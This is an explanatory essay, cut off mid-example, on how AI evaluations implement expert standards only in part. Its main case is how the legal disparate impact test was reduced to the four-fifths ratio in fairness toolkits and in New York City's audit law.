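# Partial Implementations of Expert Standards in AI Evaluation and the Authority They Keep

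## What it means to implement an expert standard only in part

An expert standard is a test, guideline or definition whose results people accept because of the institution, expertise or law behind it. Examples include clinical guidelines, the written definitions AI developers use to decide that a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and the American legal test for disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Applying such a standard to an AI system requires a concrete procedure, such as a metric, question set, scoring rubric or threshold, which measurement researchers call an operationalization. The procedure often covers only part of the standard, because covering all of it would take a court, a panel of physicians or months of expert testing, but evaluators still report the result under the standard's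 name.

Every procedure simplifies something, but a *degraded operationalization*, or partial implementation, drops or alters elements that the standard's verdict depends on. The procedure and the standard can therefore give different results for the same system. Evaluators then use the procedure as a proxy for what they want to measure. Its result deserves as much trust as the evidence for the proxy itself supports. Readers may trust it more than that because it is named after the standard, and this extra trust is *credibility transfer*.

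### Where the authority comes from

Timmermans and Epstein (2010) observe in *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* that an outside body, such as a profession, a manufacturers' association or the state, usually backs a standard. The standards discussed here have three main kinds of backing. Some have legal force. A finding of disparate impact binds an employer because a court made it, even if the employer disagrees with the reasoning. Some rest on expert procedure, as when a guideline panel systematically reviews the evidence and weighs the benefits and harms of the alternatives before recommending a treatment. Others have a record of good results, such as a diagnostic test for which most people who tested positive turned out to be ill.

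Simplifying an expert standard affects each source of its authority differently. Legal force comes from the court and its process, so a spreadsheet that reproduces one step of that process has none unless a legislature provides otherwise. A panel's endorsement covers only the recommendation as the panel wrote it, including the exceptions. A track record applies only to the exact test that earned it, so a shortened version starts without one. Outsiders can seldom check any of this, so they rely on credentials, agreement among experts and reputation, and the standard's name alone is enough to bring those to mind.

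Timmermans and Epstein, drawing on earlier work by Brunsson and Jacobsson, describe standards as a way to embed authority in rules and systems rather than in credentialed professionals. This makes standards useful where the experts are absent, since a clerk can apply a rule that took a committee years to write. It also lets someone take one part of the rule and use it elsewhere, and a reader who sees only that part has no sign that the rest was left out.

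In AI, a proxy can even become a standard itself. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic output scored by an automated classifier. Researchers came to accept it as the standard for toxicity despite its known biases. Branford and Kraft infer that measurement quality alone cannot explain the authority of benchmarks, since people kept using them after their flaws became widely known. That seems right, though the lack of better alternatives, which they also mention, probably explains much of that authority.

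### Four levels, and the gaps between them

Measurement theory helps identify where content goes missing. The political scientists Adcock and Collier distinguished four levels in *Measurement Validity* (2001), and Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted them to generative AI in *Position* (2025). The *background concept* is the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a term. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition drawn from that cluster, including what to count and how to combine the counts. The *instrument* is what does the counting, such as annotators and their guidelines, a classifier or a scoring formula. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

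Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their running example. Someone systematises the idea by choosing the groups and listing linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. A gap can arise at this stage if the list leaves out common slurs. Gaps can also arise when poorly trained annotators miss patterns that are on the list, or when evaluators apply a sound instrument to a sample of outputs unlike the ones users will see.

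An expert standard comes with its second level largely filled in, because a court or guideline panel has already argued about the meaning and written down the elements. This should help evaluators avoid a problem that Wallach and colleagues find across machine learning, where researchers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping, offer only high-level definitions, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. With a written standard, evaluators can compare the instrument with the text and see what is missing. But an engineer who knows the standard only by name still goes straight from the concept to an instrument, and then gives that instrument a label that carries authority.

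Some standards also leave the second level partly open on purpose. Watkins, McKenna and Chen point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that the right comparison population and statistical test in a disparate impact case depend on the facts of the case. Part of the standard is an instruction to use judgment, which no fixed formula contains.

The losses come in five common kinds:

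- Omission of an element. Several scholars defined democracy by universal suffrage and then used indicators that counted only men's, as Paxton showed in an analysis that Adcock and Collier retell.
- A threshold that becomes decisive. US agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the best-off group's as evidence of adverse impact, and computer scientists turned the fraction into the definition.
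- A wider scope. Researchers test a health questionnaire on one group of patients and clinics then give it to another, whose answers may mean something different.
- Replacement of human judgment. An AI model scores answers that physicians would otherwise have read, using a rubric that physicians wrote.
- Loss of a defence or exception. An employer may justify a disparity by business necessity, and a ratio of selection rates has no place for the justification.

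A partial implementation can be more lenient or stricter than the full standard, depending on what it changes. Omitting a requirement makes the proxy easier to pass than the standard, so the errors it adds are false passes. Dropping a defence makes the proxy fail practices that a court would have excused. A wider scope or a substitute judge can cause either kind of error, and nobody can tell which without looking at cases.

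### Two checks on a proxy

One check is content coverage. Adcock and Collier ask whether the indicator omits key elements of the systematised concept and whether it includes elements that do not belong there. Critics faulted Vanhanen's index of democracy on the second count. It used the share of votes going to parties other than the largest, which they argued captures the structure of a party system, a different concept.

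*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) asks whether an AI evaluation covers everything it is supposed to measure or only the part that suits automatic scoring. Caban cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the EU AI Act's taxonomy of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to the regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned the reliability of performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

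Checking coverage requires little more than comparing the text of the standard with that of its implementation. It is easy to overdo, because a missing element may rarely decide a case. Adcock and Collier therefore suggest changing the indicator to see whether the scores change. When Paxton did this with women's suffrage, the findings changed substantially.

The other check is agreement with an outside criterion. Evaluators run the proxy on cases that experts have judged by the full standard, then count the matches. Survey researchers do this when they compare official voting records with people's answers about whether they voted. Many social concepts have no such record. Expert standards are easier to check because courts and clinicians issue verdicts, but those verdicts are a useful comparison only if the experts are reasonably consistent. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) first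 checks that human experts can apply the rubric reliably, then compares the labels of a model judge (an AI model that scores another system's output) with the experts' agreed labels on responses set aside for this test.

Agreement among the raters themselves is weaker evidence. Caban points out that raters who all see the same distorted input can agree perfectly on a judgment that reflects the distortion.

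A proxy needs to be checked against the full standard both by comparing their definitions and by measuring how well their results agree, because agreement holds only for the kinds of cases compared. An index that counted only men's suffrage would match a complete one almost perfectly on present-day democracies, but it would badly overrate Switzerland in 1960, where women could not yet vote in federal elections. That error is predictable from the two definitions but not from the correlation.

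### What a pass is worth

Suppose that half of all systems meet the full standard, and that a proxy passes 95% of those that do and 60% of those that do not. Take 200 systems. Of the 100 that meet the standard, 95 pass. Of the 100 that fall short, 60 pass as well. That makes 155 passes, of which 95 are deserved:

P(meets the standard, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 0.61

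Before the test, a buyer should have put the chance that the system meets the standard at 50%. A pass raises it to about 61%, but a reader who mistakes the proxy for the standard will be almost certain that it does. For a pass to justify even 95% confidence from the same starting point, the proxy could let through only 5% of deficient systems, instead of 60%. If only a fifth of all systems meet the standard, the same pass raises the probability from 20% to 28%.

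The 60% figure is invented for the example, but systems that clearly fall short do pass tests. Caban cites an airline-booking benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

A summary statistic can hide the weakness. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* sets a target F1 score above 0.70 for the model judge. F1 combines precision (here, the share of passes that are deserved) and recall (the share of deserving systems that pass) into a single number. The proxy in the example has a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.95, so its F1 is about 0.75, which meets the target. The developers also compute precision and recall separately, which are more informative.

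Credibility transfer is the gap between 61% and what the reader believes, and it can arise without anyone making a false statement. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, describes a closely related problem called "standing substitution", in which people treat a genuine pass on a limited check as grounds for a stronger claim. They add no new evidence to support the stronger claim and forget the limits of the original check. Jing imagines a historical report whose citations all check out but whose central causal claim repeats another scholar's without testing it against the primary sources. Someone then registers the report as an established interpretation. The argument is conceptual and gives no estimate of how often this happens. It also concerns claims in papers, platforms and registries, whereas credibility transfer includes readers who draw the stronger conclusion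 unprompted, perhaps through surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to represent.

### The case for doing only part

Partial implementation is still often the sensible choice. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Kaplow (1992), explains some of the reasons, using "standard" in a narrower sense than the one above. Kaplow calls a law a rule if its content is set before people act, and a standard if its content is set when someone judges the conduct afterwards. Rules typically cost more to write but less to apply. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can cheaply work out how it applies to them. However, rules cover some conduct they should exclude and miss some they should cover. Turning a legal or clinical test into a metric largely amounts to converting a standard into a rule, and the saving can be large when the same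 question comes up thousands of times.

AI evaluations apply a standard thousands of times. Trials with real people are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks for AI agents use simulated users. Some standards cannot be applied in full. For example, a developer cannot let a mass-casualty attack go ahead to find out whether a model would help with it. A fixed procedure also treats similar cases the same way, which experts do not always do. Adcock and Collier accept that an indicator with complete content may be too cumbersome to be worth having, and they leave researchers to judge where to stop.

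Much then depends on what evaluators claim the result shows. *The argument-based approach to validity* (Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026), a paper on health measures, holds that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score within a context of use, not to the measure itself. The worked example supports this. Of the 200 systems, 45 fail the proxy, and only 5 of those 45 meet the full standard, so a fail lowers the probability that a system meets it from 50% to 11%. Evaluators could therefore use the proxy as a screen, rejecting the 45 failures and sending the 155 passes to full review. This would spare the experts 45 reviews but wrongly reject 5 systems, which many organisations would accept. The proxy would make a poor certificate, however, because 60 of the 155 passes do not meet the full standard.

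### Gaming and leaked questions

Partial implementation differs from two better-known problems, gaming a metric and leaking test questions into training data. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) gives the usual account of gaming, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and developers train to the test. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results for Llama 4. Leaked questions, which researchers call data contamination, inflate a score because a model trained on the test questions may simply recall the answers.

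In the worked example, the proxy passes 60% of the deficient systems because it does not check for what they lack, even though nobody cheats and no system has seen the questions. Fresh, secret questions would fix contamination, but the test would still omit the same element. The problems do make each other worse, though, because a developer under pressure to pass has little reason to spend effort on a requirement that the test leaves out.

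## Comparing the texts: how the four-fifths rule became a "disparate impact" score

Disparate impact is a convenient first case because every version of the standard is public: a statute, court decisions, a 1978 federal regulation, a formula from a 2015 computer science paper, and the documentation of software that computes the formula.

### The legal test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break this law without intending to. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job success, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Congress accepted the Court's reading when it amended Title VII in 1991.

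A plaintiff first has to choose a comparison population. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women applying to be firefighters in Brooklyn. A compliance team could compare Brooklyn's firefighters with the people of Brooklyn, whom they serve, or with the population of New York City, from which the fire department recruits. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population, but courts have accepted general population figures in other cases.

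A statistical disparity comes next. Courts mostly rely on significance tests, such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. Some courts also ask whether the gap is big enough to matter in practice, according to *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, an article by the computer scientist Raghavan and the law professor Kim.

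The plaintiff must also show that a particular practice caused the gap. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other staff were white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough on its own to make a case, and that the plaintiffs had to show which elements of the hiring process had caused it.

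A plaintiff who gets this far has a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence that the employer must answer it. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer equally well but that the employer refuses to adopt. Raghavan and Kim note that very few plaintiffs win this way. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel attacks much of the doctrine in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), but it sets out the same steps.

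### The 1978 guidelines

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to replace two conflicting sets of guidance on hiring tests. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with an "adverse impact" (their term for disparate impact) counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, normally with a study relating results on the procedure to job performance. Employers generally do not have to validate procedures that have no adverse impact. The agencies therefore needed a quick way to identify procedures that did.

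The four-fifths rule divides the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by the rate of the group with the highest rate. In the EEOC's codified text (2024), a ratio below four-fifths "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact", and a ratio above four-fifths generally will not.

The regulation then qualifies both halves of the rule. A smaller difference may still be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the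 same procedure's results elsewhere. If an employer kept no records and employs fewer members of a group than would be expected from the labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

In their preamble, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the agencies described the four-fifths rule as a "rule of thumb" and a practical way to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies, and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination. They also warned against applying it automatically, because an employer that had recruited widely might look worse than it was, and one whose reputation had scared off applicants might look better.

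According to the preamble, employers had argued that a hiring process with no overall adverse impact should be treated as lawful even if one part of it, such as a written test, screened out minority applicants. Employee representatives replied that hiring some members of a group does not excuse discrimination against others. The agencies declined to settle this question of law. They decided only that they would usually focus their limited resources on employers whose overall hiring process had an adverse impact. An applicant rejected because of the written test could still complain to an agency and go to court.

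In the 1978 rule, four agencies stated what they would usually treat as evidence. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), which addresses automated hiring tools, the EEOC repeated that the ratio is only a rule of thumb and no substitute for a significance test.

### From regulation to formula

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed a definition that a program could check. A data set contains a protected attribute X, where 1 marks the majority group and 0 the minority, and a decision C, such as "will hire". The data set "has disparate impact" if

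Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and colleagues reconstruct the path from the regulation to this formula as a series of small edits to one sentence. Feldman and colleagues may not have reasoned this way, but the logical reconstruction is still useful because it shows that each edit looks harmless on its own.

The starting sentence already leaves out the exceptions, where the agencies recorded most of what they knew about how the ratio fails.

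The first edit, which replaces "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of" with "defines", is the most damaging in the chain. Under the regulation, the agencies consider the ratio as evidence and may decide that it is outweighed. The edited sentence makes the ratio decisive, leaving out the agencies' judgment along with causation, business necessity and alternatives.

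The second edit turns "selection rate" into "positive outcome rate" and extends the rule from employment to any decision with a good and a bad outcome. In hiring, it is usually clear which outcome is good. Watkins and colleagues point out that this is less clear when a court grants bail to someone who cannot afford it. The result also depends on which outcome is counted. Raghavan and Kim describe a process that selects 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.81 and passes the four-fifths rule. The same process rejects 10% of white applicants and 27% of Black applicants, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be rejected.

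The third edit replaces race, sex and ethnic groups with a binary attribute. Suppose an employer selects 50% of its majority applicants, 60% of applicants from minority group B and 30% from minority group C, and that B and C have the same number of applicants. A binary attribute merges B and C into a single minority with a selection rate of 45%, and the formula gives 0.9. The guidelines compare group C with the most selected group, B, and C's rate is half of B's, well below four-fifths.

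The fourth edit is to compare each group with the majority group instead of the group with the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 40% of white applicants, who are the majority, and 60% of Asian applicants, the formula gives 1.5, which counts as no disparate impact. The regulation covers "any race, sex, or ethnic group", so the relevant ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, and the agencies would generally have regarded it as evidence of adverse impact on white applicants.

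Finally, the definition is relative to a data set, whose rows become the comparison population. Whoever assembled the data set has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, who belongs in that population, which is the first question in a disparate impact case in court.

| | Title VII in court | 1978 guidelines | 2015 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Population chosen on the facts of the case | Each group against the one with the highest rate | Minority against majority, within one data set |
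| Disparity | Statistical significance, often with the size of the gap | Ratio below four-fifths, with exceptions | Ratio of 0.8 or less |
| Causation | A particular practice must cause the gap | Overall process first, then its components | Absent |
| Defence | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | Normally a validation study | Absent |
| Alternatives | Plaintiff may show a less discriminatory practice | Employer looks for one during validation | Absent |
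| Result | Liability | Attention from an agency | "Has disparate impact" |

Some of this is easy to repair. Watkins and colleagues suggest computing the ratio in both directions and taking the smaller value, so the choice of denominator no longer matters. They then restate the test as a range of acceptable ratios, but their equation (3) gives the upper limit as 1/(1 − τ), where τ is the threshold. With τ = 0.8, that would allow ratios up to 5. The range they describe, 0.8 to 1.25, requires 1/τ. For more than two groups, they divide each group's rate by the highest rate and report the lowest result, which undoes the third and fourth edits. New York City's hiring law also uses ratios of this kind. None of these repairs restores a defence or a causal link, and the first edit, which turned evidence into a definition, remains.

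Feldman and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. A technical paper may define its terms as it likes, so a stipulated definition is not false, and nobody can optimise a model against a multi-factor legal test. The remaining criticism is mostly about the name. Under a label such as "selection rate ratio", the formula would be a modest and useful statistic. Watkins and colleagues ask researchers to stop calling it "disparate impact", which seems right and would take almost no effort.

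### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

The ratio measures how far apart two selection rates are. A significance test also accounts for the sample size, which can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so under the formula the data set has disparate impact. But if the employer had chosen the 8 hires at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 65% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have made the rates equal. The formula leaves out the guidelines' exception for small numbers, which covers this situation.

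Now suppose a large company hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.9, which passes comfortably. The usual test for a difference between two proportions divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (0.50 − 0.45) / √(0.475 × 0.525 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 7.1

Values beyond about 2 are conventionally significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred billion times. If the company had hired women at the same rate as men, it would have hired 500 more women. People could disagree about whether a five-point gap is also significant "in practical terms", as the guidelines require. Someone applying the guidelines has to argue that point, but a program that only checks the ratio against 0.8 reports a pass without considering it.

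Significance tests have the opposite weakness. Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough data, the tests detect tiny, idiosyncratic differences that may not deserve legal action, and with too little, they miss real discrimination. In one of their examples, a firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. They rightly call this disparity clearly more meaningful than the same rates among 10 men and 10 women, but it still isn't significant at the conventional 5% level (z is about 1.6). At these rates, reaching that level takes roughly 145 applicants of each sex. Courts therefore have good reason to consider both the size of a gap and its significance, and not to replace one fixed cut-off with another.

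The ratio is also stricter for selective employers. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with the firm from the earlier example, which hires 90% and 73%. The first firm fails with a ratio of 0.75, though its rates differ by only half a percentage point, while the second passes with a gap of 17 points. The first firm is not obviously the bigger threat to equal opportunity.

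Courts have mostly recognized the limits of the four-fifths rule. In 1988 a Supreme Court opinion described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and several federal appeals courts have since refused to treat it as decisive. The ratio is still weak evidence in court, so Watkins and colleagues overstate the point when they call the metric "irrelevant" to a legal finding. Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which a ratio below four-fifths was enough for a *prima facie* case, and others in which it was not, often because the samples were small. They also cite cases against Chicago, Memphis and Boston to show that a ratio above four-fifths does not automatically clear an employer.

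### The software

Fairness toolkits are software packages that measure, and sometimes try to reduce, differences in how a model treats groups of people. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven of them as of 16 February 2022. Six had a suggested threshold of 80%. The documentation of Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring-software company pymetrics, described the four-fifths ratio as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", a reading the EEOC had disclaimed in 1978. Aequitas applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other statistics too, including false positive rates. Its users were told that a model inside the range would pass the audit. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending rather than employment. Salesforce's Einstein and Fairplay's mortgage monitor applied it in finance, where the anti-discrimination rules are different and stricter.

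The survey is now historical. Watkins and colleagues count more than 600,000 downloads across the toolkits and treat this as a measure of the possible harm, but about 392,000 of those downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one toolkit that suggested no threshold. The three other toolkits with download figures total about 284,000, and these figures don't show how many people used the toolkits or how many of those users had a legal question. The paper also overstates its claim about naming. It describes Fairlearn as the only toolkit that avoids the name "disparate impact", but its table lists "adverse impact ratio" for two of the others and "4/5 test" for a third.

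Comparing documents like these can show what the formula lost on its way from the regulation and catch a plain misstatement of the law such as Audit-AI's, but it cannot show that anyone was misled. A developer might run the check, see 0.85, and still call a lawyer. Finding out would require watching what developers do with the score, and the paper contains only one such observation, in a footnote. A data scientist using Fairlearn looked for a recommended threshold, which Fairlearn's developers had deliberately left out, then went to AI Fairness 360 and adopted its 80%. The anecdote does not show whether the data scientist thought 80% was the law or just needed somewhere to draw a line.

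### Tuning a model to pass

In 1978, the agencies expected to review decisions employers had already made. Developers often use the ratio earlier, while still building the model, and Raghavan and Kim argue that this changes how much weight a passing ratio deserves.

Researchers use the ratio as a constraint on training, looking for the most accurate model whose selection ratio is at least four-fifths. Commercial developers tend to work by trial and error. They build a model, test it for gaps in selection rates, remove the data fields that contribute to any significant gap, and repeat until the model passes. Companies describe this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination. It may also be a way to avoid lawsuits, because a plaintiff has little basis for a case against a model that passes the test a court is likely to use.

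The ratio does not measure how well the model predicts. A model that accepts applicants at random passes, apart from chance variation. The ratio also depends on whose applications are in the test data, which the developer chooses. Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.6. If the developer adds 50 very strong female candidates and the model selects 45 of them, it has now selected 75 of 150 women, and the ratio rises to 1 even though the model hasn't changed. The choice of data can also change the result without anyone intending it, since a model that passes on applicants from New York may fail on applicants from Atlanta.

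Another difficulty is that most hiring models produce a score, not a yes or no. A developer can pick a cut-off at which men and women pass at equal rates, even though the men cluster at the top of the ranking. If the recruiter then interviews from the top down, women are at a disadvantage that the test does not measure. For tools that search a database and recommend ten people, it is unclear who counts as an applicant, because nobody has applied.

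Raghavan and Kim would keep these tests in audits carried out before a model goes into use. One advantage they describe appears when a company trains a model on biased performance reviews. If its managers have always marked women down, a model that does the same will look accurate when measured against those reviews. The selection ratio does not use the reviews, so their bias cannot hide the gap. Pressure to pass can also push a company to search for a model that is just as accurate with a smaller disparity, and research on machine learning suggests that such models often exist. Raghavan and Kim would add measures of how well the model predicts overall, how well it predicts for each group, and whether the same score means the same thing across groups. They would not give companies legal immunity for passing.

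Defenders of the rule can reply that most of this is irrelevant, since regulators only ever offered the ratio as a screen. They are reading the regulation correctly. A crude ratio is also easier to forgive in a screen, because a false alarm leads to a closer look and not to a verdict.

But an employer that stayed above four-fifths could generally skip validation, which is technical and expensive. The agencies said in the preamble that employers could usually avoid the guidelines altogether by using procedures with no adverse impact. That gave employers a reason to aim for four-fifths from the start. Developers who tune a model to 0.8 are automating a practice the guidelines had already encouraged, but they tend to leave out the agencies' reservation that individuals could still sue.

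### The guidelines in 2026

In February 2026 the chair of the EEOC, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether disparate impact liability, as the EEOC interpreted it, was constitutional. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that it was not. It argued that the guidelines allow for liability based on unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers balanced. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department held a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, then discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself discrimination.

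The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. On its reading, tests and educational requirements are presumed to be job-related, an employer needs only a rational business purpose, and the plaintiff must prove both specific causation and an equally effective alternative. It also objects to the burden of validation, counting 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation depending on the type of study. It does not discuss the four-fifths figure.

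The Office of Legal Counsel's worry about incentives still applies to the figure, and it overlaps with what Raghavan and Kim describe. In both accounts, people manage a statistic when it can trigger consequences for them. Raghavan and Kim would respond by measuring more things, and the Office of Legal Counsel by making those consequences much harder to trigger.

One objection to the opinion is practical. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Until Congress passes new laws, she considers Title VII one of the few tools for accountability, because it raises the question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A rule focused mainly on intent is poorly suited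 to this problem because there may have been no intent.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also faces objections based on the legal texts. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office acknowledges this and answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power. The 1991 amendment also requires employers to demonstrate that a practice is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that most practices are. In the opinion's favor, the Supreme Court warned in a 2015 housing case that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. The courts will have to settle the matter, because the opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges, and Title VII itself has not been amended.

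The federal government is moving to withdraw the guidelines but has not yet done so. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, deleted references to them from its own regulations, citing the June opinion. The change took effect on 31 July, and the law firm NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects it to have limited practical impact on private employers. The EEOC has put rescission on its regulatory agenda, which the National Law Review describes as a statement of intent and not a change in existing law. It has also sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have published a proposed or final rule rescinding the guidelines.

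### What is left of 0.8

If the EEOC completes the rescission, it will withdraw its statement of how it would usually interpret a ratio. The part that mattered most to employers was the assurance that a ratio above four-fifths would generally not count as evidence against them. A company that tuned its hiring model to 0.81 was relying on this assurance. The company may lose little in practice, because the EEOC is unlikely to bring cases based on effects alone while it follows the June opinion, and the assurance never covered lawsuits by individuals.

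The guidelines were the number's only official source. Title VII contains no threshold, and the courts that mention four-fifths took it from the guidelines. Judges can still reasonably treat a ratio of 0.6 as a sign of a large gap, but they could make that judgment about effect size without a line at 0.8. The figure's remaining authority comes from habit, since it is written into software and tutorials and has been a common reference point for almost fifty years. That makes it useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't show that a system at 0.82 is lawful or that one at 0.78 is not.

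The legal test could also change while toolkits keep computing the score in the same way. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, plaintiffs would need much stronger evidence on causation and alternatives, neither of which the formula measures. A score of 0.6 would then be even less useful for predicting the outcome of a case than it is today.

Rescission could make the ratio harder to calculate. The federal government uses the guidelines to ask employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by race, sex and ethnic group, and a selection ratio cannot be calculated without those records. The EEOC also plans to end the annual report in which employers give it the demographic make-up of their workforce. The law firm Seyfarth says this would remove the government's most comprehensive source of such data. Workforce totals cannot replace applicant records,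 but the agencies would have used the totals to draw an inference against an employer that kept no applicant records.

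## Records of mandated audits: New York City's hiring law

Under the 1978 guidelines, employers kept their selection figures on file in case a federal agency asked for them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain hiring software in New York City have had to publish such figures. This makes it possible to compare what an audit measured with what companies and newspapers then claimed about it.

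### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day a tool is used in violation of the law counts as a separate violation.

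The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rule after two rounds of public comment and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The statute defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must at least test the tool's disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. DCWP's rule reduces this test to the division used in the four-fifths rule. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the group's impact ratio. The auditor does this for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

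Local Law 144 sets no passing mark for audits. Under DCWP's guidance, employers do not have to act on the results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. A company could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool, and comply fully with the law. It would still be subject to other anti-discrimination laws, because the statute preserves candidates' right to sue.

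DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the section of the federal guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule. The division is consistent, but the city's rule sets no threshold and requires no significance test or validation study. It also doesn't cover causation, business necessity or alternatives, which are part of the legal test. Leaving out the threshold avoids the mistake of treating 0.8 as conclusive, but readers then have to choose their own threshold, and 0.8 is the obvious choice.

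In the rule's sample report, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up about 0.7%. The exemption is statistically sensible, since a single decision can change such a ratio by 0.11. But as a result, reports repeatedly omit the ratios of the same small groups, mostly Indigenous peoples.

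### Tools that give scores

Many hiring tools give each candidate a score, and there is no selection rate to calculate until the employer chooses a cut-off. DCWP first proposed comparing the groups' mean scores. It then switched to a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio divides each group's scoring rate by the highest one. Using the median amounts to assuming that every employer advances the top half of its applicants.

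Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed how much this assumption can hide. They work for Holistic AI, a London firm that carries out these audits, and they were writing about the draft rule, whose median calculation DCWP kept in the final version. In one of their constructed examples, two groups have normally distributed scores with the same mean, 50, but different spreads. Take standard deviations of 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the median-based ratio is exactly 1. Now suppose the employer sets the cut-off at 70:

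- In the narrow group, 70 is 20/6 = 3.33 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.04% of candidates pass.
- In the wide group, 70 is 20/14 = 1.43 standard deviations above the mean, and about 7.7% pass.

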